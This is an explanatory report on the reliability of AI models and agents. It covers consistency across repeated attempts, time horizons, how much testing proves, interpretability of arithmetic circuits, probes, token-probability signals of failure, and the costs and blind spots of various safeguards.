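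Astra's first attempt at a task is a good guide to whether it will complete that task consistently. If it completes a task once, the estimated chance that it will do so 20 times in a row is 80% (46.89 divided by 58.31). Kimi K3, an open model, completed 93.89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, more than any other model, but its chance of completing a task every time was only 17.60%. A company that can check each result and try again might prefer Kimi K3, but one that lets an agent pay invoices without supervision would do better with Astra or with Claude Opus 5, which had the highest rate of consistent success at 47.53%.

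*CausalDS* (2026) found a similar contrast when it gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 data-analysis tasks. It plotted how often each model succeeded at least once, and how often it succeeded every time, as the number of attempts grew. If a model solves a task in nine of ten attempts, any five of those attempts include at least one success, but only half of the possible sets of five contain no failure. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, Astra's two curves stayed close together and almost flat, while those for GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B were far apart by five attempts.

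Astra was much less consistent when it had to give a range of values instead of a single answer, and its worst attempt got sharply worse as the number of attempts grew. A model that is consistent on one kind of output is therefore not necessarily consistent on another, even within the same set of tasks.

An agent's failures can be more consistent than its successes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It never completed 63 of them, always completed 12, and had mixed results on the other 12. About 90% of its failed runs came from the 63 tasks it never completed. A single run of each task would have shown failure on all 63, but it couldn't have distinguished dependable successes from lucky ones.

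Newer models seem to be less inconsistent in this way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that they solve the tasks within their reach in a larger share of repeated attempts. This held on every benchmark in the study except HealthBench, which covers medical questions. On three of the benchmarks, including FrontierMath, the gains were larger for harder tasks. These results are compatible with the finding that larger Qwen3 models became less consistent on hard questions, because error-incoherence measures only the errors, and a model can succeed more often while its errors vary more.

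### Time horizons at two success rates

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

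Some of this gap would appear even if a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t would then be

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. With h at 60 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, and the length at which the model succeeds 99% of the time would be only 52 seconds. The measured 15 minutes is somewhat shorter than 19, as we would expect if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and the model fails some short ones for reasons unrelated to their length.

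An 80% horizon of 15 minutes describes a model's average success rate on 15-minute tasks, not its chance of completing a particular one. A model that always completes 80% of these tasks and never completes the rest would have the same horizon as one with an 80% chance on each. Users of the first model need to know which tasks it can do, and they can't learn that from the horizon.

### How much a good record proves

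The most direct way to predict a model's behaviour on a task is to run the task several times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt can pass a few runs and still have some chance of failing. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass four runs in a row 81% of the time. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and few users will run one prompt that many times.

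Consistent errors take far less testing to find. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks involving email, calendars and bills. The agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. At that rate, three trial runs would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time. Even the best model in the test, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half the tasks in all three identical runs.

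Even a careful record may not hold in the next round of testing. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that results varied between repeats on 25.3% of its 87 tasks. In a separate set of repeats on 50 of the 87 tasks, with the same configuration, results varied on 46.0%. At the first rate, a random selection of 50 would have included about 13 varying tasks, but 23 varied. Unless the selection happened to favour unstable tasks, the first round missed many of them.

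Changing the software around a model can affect its results as much as repeating the test. On ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in an environment called Pi and 38.1% of the time in Claude Code. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. A company that tests an agent in one environment and deploys it in another should repeat the tests in the second, including the tasks the agent had always completed in the first.

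## Can looking inside a model warn of its failures?

Testing finds failures only on the inputs tested. If researchers knew the rule a model followed, they could also work out which untested inputs would make the model fail.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, give an example from earlier work. A transformer with a single layer had reached 99% accuracy on addition, but it worked out each carry from one pair of digits alone. On 555 + 446, this rule gives:

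- The units add up to 11, so the last digit is 1 and the tens get a carry.
- The tens add up to 9, and the carry makes 10, so the next digit is 0.
- The hundreds should now get a carry too. But the tens digits, 5 and 4, do not reach 10 on their own, so the rule adds nothing and the next digit is 9.

The model answered 0901 instead of 1001. Someone who knows the rule can predict both the kind of problem that causes errors and the exact wrong answer.

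Language models are harder to read in this way because so many rules can affect one answer. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the important neurons for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, but the labels did little to explain its wrong answers. Small uncertainties about each rule also add up. Suppose 100 rules affect the gap between the logits of the right answer and its closest rival, and a researcher knows each rule's effect to within about 0.1. If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by about 1 (0.1 × √100), so the researcher can't reliably predict whether the model will answer correctly when the true gap is smaller than that.

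An explanation may also hold only for the inputs researchers used to find it. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, used problems that the model solved.

### Carries that run the length of a sum

Quirke and colleagues set out to fix the single-layer model's weakness and then check how the improved models worked. Addition is difficult for a transformer because it writes the leftmost digit first. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the first digit is 1 only because adding the units produces a carry that runs through every column.

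The algorithm they found handles this by giving each column one of three values:

| Sum of the two digits | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0 | no carry |
| 10 or more | 1 | a carry |
| exactly 9 | U | a carry only if one arrives from the right |

An uncertain column (U) takes the value of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both U and the units are 1, so all three columns produce a carry. The units column has nothing to its right, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0. The model therefore resolves every uncertain column before it writes its first digit, and the method is exact for numbers of any length.

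The researchers trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits and extra examples of long carries. They tested each model on a million questions, and 29 of the 46 made fewer than ten errors.

Random tests can miss the hardest addition problems, in which a carry runs the full length of the sum. This happens only when the units add up to at least 10 and each remaining column adds up to exactly 9. About 45 in a million random five-digit sums meet this condition, but only about one in 2.2 billion ten-digit sums does, so a million random ten-digit questions would almost certainly include none. Testers can write these cases themselves, but only if they know that long carries are the weak point.

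To check the mechanism, Quirke and colleagues searched the models for components that did each part of the algorithm, then switched those components off to see whether the expected errors appeared. All 27 accurate models that could add had every required part, though not always in the same attention heads. In four models, they also used activation patching to change only the carry that decided a digit, and this changed all the digits that depended on it and no others.

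Researchers kept 48 of the 152 components in one five-digit model and set the rest to their average outputs. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. With the original 48 and a harsher method of disabling the rest, it retained 62%.

This is the best evidence on this subject that a network carries out a known algorithm, but it doesn't prove that the network will never fail. The algorithm is provably correct, but the claim that the models follow it rests on experiments. A circuit that reproduces 94% of the accuracy leaves out something the full model needs to get nearly everything right. Subtraction was harder to explain. In models that did both operations, the circuits initially retained between 19% and 66% of subtraction accuracy. The researchers say they later found the cause of this gap and closed it.

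Finding the circuit in accurate models also doesn't show that examining circuits would help researchers identify an inaccurate model. To test this, they would have to examine models without knowing their scores and predict from the circuits which models fail, and on which sums.

The method depends on conditions that large language models rarely meet. Quirke and colleagues knew the right answer to every question and which cases were hard. Their models had about 10 million parameters, read numbers one digit at a time and did only arithmetic. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, and Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by a different method, so a description of how a small model adds would not apply to it. Quirke and colleagues suggest that larger models could in principle learn the exact algorithm with suitable training. For most other tasks, such as giving advice or summarising a contract,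 researchers have no exact algorithm to look for.

### A readable constraint that does not change the answer

Researchers can study whether a model has represented a particular fact, and whether that fact affects its answer, without knowing the full algorithm it uses. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) did this in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* for questions like the one about walking to the car wash.

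The study used 100 scenarios with an unstated constraint, such as the need to have the car there, along with versions that removed the constraint or stated it. Two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, were each right about 76% of the time when the constraint was unstated and 94% when it was stated.

The researchers then trained probes on the internal values at the last token of the prompt to tell versions with the unstated constraint from versions without it. On scenarios the probes had not seen, they were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B (at layer 27) and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B (at layer 20). But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the model preferred the right answer, with a rank correlation of 0.125 in Qwen3-14B and 0.224 in GPT-OSS-20B, where 1 is perfect agreement.

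A probe can succeed by picking up a pattern that no later layer of the model uses, much as Gemma-3-4B-it held a readable but mostly unused copy of the state when given the Dallas question. A probe can also pick up something other than what its designers intended. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B was already 87.5% accurate at layer 4, which is so early that it may have relied on telltale words in the edited prompts rather than on any inference about where the car has to be.

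To test for use, Li and colleagues took the internal state at the last token of a prompt that stated the constraint and copied it into the same position in a prompt that did not:

| Model | Version receiving the copy | Lead of the right answer before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint unstated | 1.40 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | Constraint removed | 1.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint unstated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
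| GPT-OSS-20B | Constraint removed | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The lead is the difference in log probability between the right answer and the wrong one. In Qwen3-14B, the lead's rise of 6.38 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, the copy had no real effect.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it in the decision. The evidence for this is fairly good in Qwen3-14B. If the copied state had contained a ready-made preference for driving instead of the constraint, it should have reversed the answers when the constraint did not apply. On average, it only halved the original answer's lead in those cases.

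The case is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that normally writes a chain of thought before it answers. Its preference at the end of the prompt may not predict its final choice well. Later layers can also collect information from earlier words, which the copy left unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that a change at one position in one layer was not enough, but it does not show where the constraint stops mattering.

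The researchers also changed the instructions, for example by telling ten models to reason step by step or list the preconditions first. Average accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points when the constraint applied and fell by roughly 40 points when it did not. According to the researchers, the instructions made models mention the constraint whether or not it was relevant. But a grading error like the one in the car-wash study, where the grader applied a constraint that did not hold, could produce the same pattern. The size of these drops needs checking, because the paper lists an impossible accuracy of −2% in a related test of longer reasoning.

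### Uncertainty in the written steps

Patching requires access to the model's internal values, which companies rarely give for their commercial models. Some companies do reveal the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these probabilities can warn of a wrong answer.

The researchers measured how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives for each token in a written solution, how far the most likely token led the second most likely, and three similar quantities. They trained a classifier to predict failure from the averages and extremes of these measurements, first over the first 128 tokens, then over longer stretches, up to the full solution.

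The researchers distinguish two patterns. In committed failure, the classifier does best on an early part of the solution, and later tokens dilute the signal. They take this to mean that the model has settled on a wrong path. In persistent uncertainty, the classifier keeps improving until the end because the model never settles. A model that commits early may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case asking it again would not help.

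The researchers tested nine models, from the small Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions in mathematics, science and programming. Of 23 cases, each a model on one set of questions, they classed 14 as committed and 9 as persistent. They defined a committed case as one where an early stretch of the solution is more informative than the full solution, so it is no surprise that they report all 14 fit their prediction of the same pattern. They also compared the full solution with the best of up to six early stretches. If all six were only as informative as the full solution and their errors were independent, the best one would still score higher 98% of the time. The stretches overlap, which lowers that figure, but chance could still account for many of the small differences. The average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was statistically clear in only a few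 cases.

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged answers are wrong as the classifier flags more answers. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores the share of all answers that are wrong. Gemma4-31B got about 22% of a set of graduate-level science questions wrong, so guessing would score about 0.22. The classifier scored 0.45 from the first 512 tokens and 0.40 from the full solution, which is about twice as good as guessing but far from reliable.

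Asking the same question 15 times and checking how often the answers agreed worked much better than using token probabilities. On the science questions, agreement scored about 0.78 for three models, compared with about 0.42 for token probabilities. Agreement worked better even for Gemma4-31B, a committed case, for which repeated answers should have been misleading. Combining the two signals added another 0.03 to 0.05, which could be chance.

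The token probabilities may be more useful for deciding when to ask again. With Gemma4-31B, Thoria and colleagues could skip the repeats on the 30% of questions where the model seemed most certain, and none of the 20 questions that the majority vote got wrong were among those skipped. Skipping these repeats would cut the average from 15 answers per question to 10.8. But with only 20 wrong answers to test on, the method's true miss rate could be as high as about 14%.

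The classifier needs several hundred marked answers from the same model to the same kind of question. The researchers also left out cases with too few failures to analyse, such as a model that got only 1.1% of school maths problems wrong. The study therefore doesn't show whether the classifier would warn users of a highly reliable model about its rare errors, which is the warning they would most want.

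### Probes compared with stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own stated confidence. According to earlier work reviewed in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it. It also tends to be too high.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with a probe's estimates on questions about future events. When the model gave a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right only 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the stated figures and 4.4 for the probe. A probe can help even if it reads information the model doesn't use, as long as its output rises and falls with the chance that the answer is right.

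*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested, although the gains in mathematics were modest. Most earlier evidence came from models without reasoning training. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models are overconfident on factual questions too, while a probe on their internal values is well calibrated. It proposes training models to state the probe's estimate instead of their own, which would give users better-calibrated confidence without access to the internal values.

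A probe may succeed partly by recognising hard questions, which a person could often do without looking inside the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Once the researchers accounted for difficulty, the model's internal values early in its reasoning did little to help predict which answers would be right across different questions. They still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty does not fully explain the probe's success.

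Results on new tasks are mixed. The forecasting probe kept its advantage on questions from two news sources absent from its training. On one of them, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But these were still forecasting questions. According to research cited in *Not One Belief* (2026), signals of truthfulness inside a model carry over poorly from one dataset to another, so a probe trained on trivia may be a poor guide to errors in legal questions.

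Probes can also miss failures on the kinds of task they were trained on. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates near misses from capability gaps, which are roughly problems that the model had little chance of solving from the start. Its probe was less reliable at warning of failure on capability gaps, where it gave wrong solutions at least a 50% chance of being right more often than it did for near misses.

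### What each safeguard costs and what it misses

A user can combine monitoring with checks that need no access to the model's internal values:

| Safeguard | Main cost | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing variants before use | Writing and marking many versions | Narrow rules that the testers suspect | Rules that nobody thought to test |
| Asking repeatedly | Several answers for every question | Occasional slips | The same mistake every time |
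| External verification | A program or a person to check each answer | Any error in the part being checked | Errors in everything else |
| Abstention | Questions left unanswered | Errors made with low confidence | Errors made with high confidence |
| Internal monitoring | Marked answers for training, and access to internal values | Errors like those in its training data | Errors on unfamiliar tasks and on problems beyond the model's reach |

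Testing variants takes a lot of work at the start and none afterwards. Li and colleagues collected 54,400 answers to the four versions of their 100 scenarios, nearly 4,000 for each of 14 models. The scenarios cover everyday choices with a hidden constraint, and anyone testing a new model would have to collect answers again.

Where a reliable check exists, external verification catches the widest range of errors, because it works whatever caused them. A simulator can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi with very little computation, but a doctor may need nearly as long to check a medical summary as to write it.

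Abstention works only as well as the confidence score it relies on. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%. The forecasting model would answer when it stated 93% confidence, but with a true accuracy of 70% it would lose half a point per question on average. Work cited in *Not One Belief* found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later decline to answer than of whether its answer was right. A model that chooses when to abstain may therefore decline questions it would have got right and answer ones it gets wrong.

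Internal monitoring takes little computation, since a trained probe doesn't need the model to generate extra answers. The burden comes from false alarms, especially when the model makes few errors. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a monitor that catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the right answers would flag 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones. Someone would have to check all 114 to find the 16 errors, and the monitor would miss the other four.

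A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but only 60% if they miss the same ones. Checking whether repeated answers agree and checking confidence scores are likely to miss the same errors, because a model that makes the same mistake every time may also be confident about it. For an agent that pays invoices, a program that compares each payment with the original order would be a better second check, since it does not depend on the model being unsure.
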